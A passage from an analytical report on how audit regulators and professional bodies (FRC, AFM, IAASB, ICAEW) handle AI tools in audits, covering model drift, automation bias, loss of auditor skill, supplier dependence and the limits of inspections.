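This is a good argument for not demanding perfection, but it depends on an estimate of how likely the tool is to have drifted, which a firm that doesn't test for drift doesn't have. The average also hides differences between clients. Where the tool has drifted, the audit misses 70%, and investors in those companies gain nothing from better audits elsewhere. The auditor must reduce the risk to an acceptably low level on every audit, so the firm still has to find those clients.

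#### The loss of skill is outside its scope

The FRC mentions that AI could erode human knowledge and expertise over time, but classes this as an organisational risk and limits its guidance to quality risks on audits that use the tools. These risks are hard to separate, because if auditors forget how to recognise a lease, the quality of individual audits suffers as soon as the tool that identifies leases becomes less accurate.

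The AFM expects firms to ask which procedures receive less human attention because of generative AI, and how this will affect auditors' skills in the short, medium and long term. It doesn't say how to find out, but a firm could give auditors a few contracts each year to read without the tool and see whether they find fewer leases than before.

### How the profession replied

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), a professional body, gathered reactions to the guidance in *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026). Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology faculty board, found the guidance's three categories of risk a useful place to start. But he was disappointed that it gave automation bias only one paragraph while covering process and compliance in such detail, and he worried about professional judgement in the long term.

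The guidance refers to automation bias in several places, including its advice on training, review and approving an agent's steps. Clark's criticism is still right in substance, because these references mostly tell auditors to be aware of the bias. The guidance explains at length how to test the tool, but it contains no test of whether reviewers catch errors. Planting false summaries among the outputs would be one way to test this.

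Clark also wanted advice on dealing with suppliers, since most AI in auditing comes as a feature added to an existing product. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, said the guidance assumes teams of technology and methodology specialists, which smaller firms don't have, and that these firms will depend heavily on outside providers. The most useful addition for them might be a short list of questions for suppliers, such as when the model last changed, what the supplier tested afterwards, and whether the firm can refuse an update in January.

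Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accounting firm RSM UK, a member of the working group that contributed to the guidance, reported healthy interest in it, though some readers found it dense. He stressed that no firm can guarantee the right output every time, because the possible inputs are too varied. That is a reason to test regularly on many cases rather than rely on a single approval. It is also a reason to be careful about what counts as drift, since some failures will be random.

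Some firms may already do more than the 2025 review found. EY told Alkan that it monitors its AI tools for drift, but the article doesn't explain what EY measures, how often, or what result would make it withdraw a tool. "Monitoring for drift" could mean planting errors in ledgers every quarter or tracking the distribution of inputs, which would miss new kinds of fraud.

### Should the standards themselves change?

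The IAASB held eight roundtables in the second half of 2025 with 243 participants from six continents, including auditors, regulators and investors. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants thought ISQM 1 and ISA 220 (Revised) provided a strong foundation, but wanted more clarity about tools whose workings are hard to see, that adapt over time, or that give different answers to the same question.

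Participants said some firms use tiered certification, repeated testing, ongoing monitoring and procedures for escalating odd behaviour. Practice varied greatly between firms. The participants chose to take part, so their accounts are better evidence of what the more active firms do than of what is typical.

In December 2025 the IAASB decided to write non-authoritative guidance and leave its standards unchanged. It planned to discuss an action plan in March 2026. Possible subjects included certification, continuing monitoring and professional scepticism. The board argued that guidance is faster to produce and easier to update. This is a serious advantage when tools change every few months. A rule written about chatbots in 2024, for example, would already be out of date because it would not cover agents.

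Firms can ignore non-binding guidance on drift, and those most likely to follow it already have the staff to test for drift. Regulators could combine flexible guidance with a short binding requirement. For example, the standard could require a firm to test each important tool on current-year data at a set minimum interval, and leave the choice of test to the guidance. Such a rule would go out of date slowly because it would not depend on the technology.

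### What inspections have revealed so far

Regulators can't tell from reviewing a firm's policies whether the firm follows them or whether they work. Inspections of finished audits come closer to testing this, because inspectors can see what the auditor did with a tool's output. In July 2026, the FRC (2026) published an annual review that combined inspections of audit files with its assessments of firms' systems of quality management. Combining them helps here because a drifting tool is a fault in the firm's system, but the errors it causes are in the audit files.

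The FRC has also planned a review of generative AI at eight firms. A limited search in early December 2026 found no published results of this review, and no inspection finding from late 2026 that model drift had caused a deficient audit. The regulator's most recent guidance on AI aims instead to help firms stay independent when they use technology, as Umesh (2026) reported in November in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*.

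The absence of findings is weak evidence that the tools are working. An inspector normally reads the audit file. If a model missed 48 bad entries, the file would still look complete, because it would contain the entries the model flagged and a record of how the auditor resolved them. To discover the failure, the inspector would have to plant errors in the client's ledger and rerun the tool, or ask the firm for its latest results from such a test. Judging by the FRC's 2024 account, many firms would have had no such results, only a certification form and a count of users.
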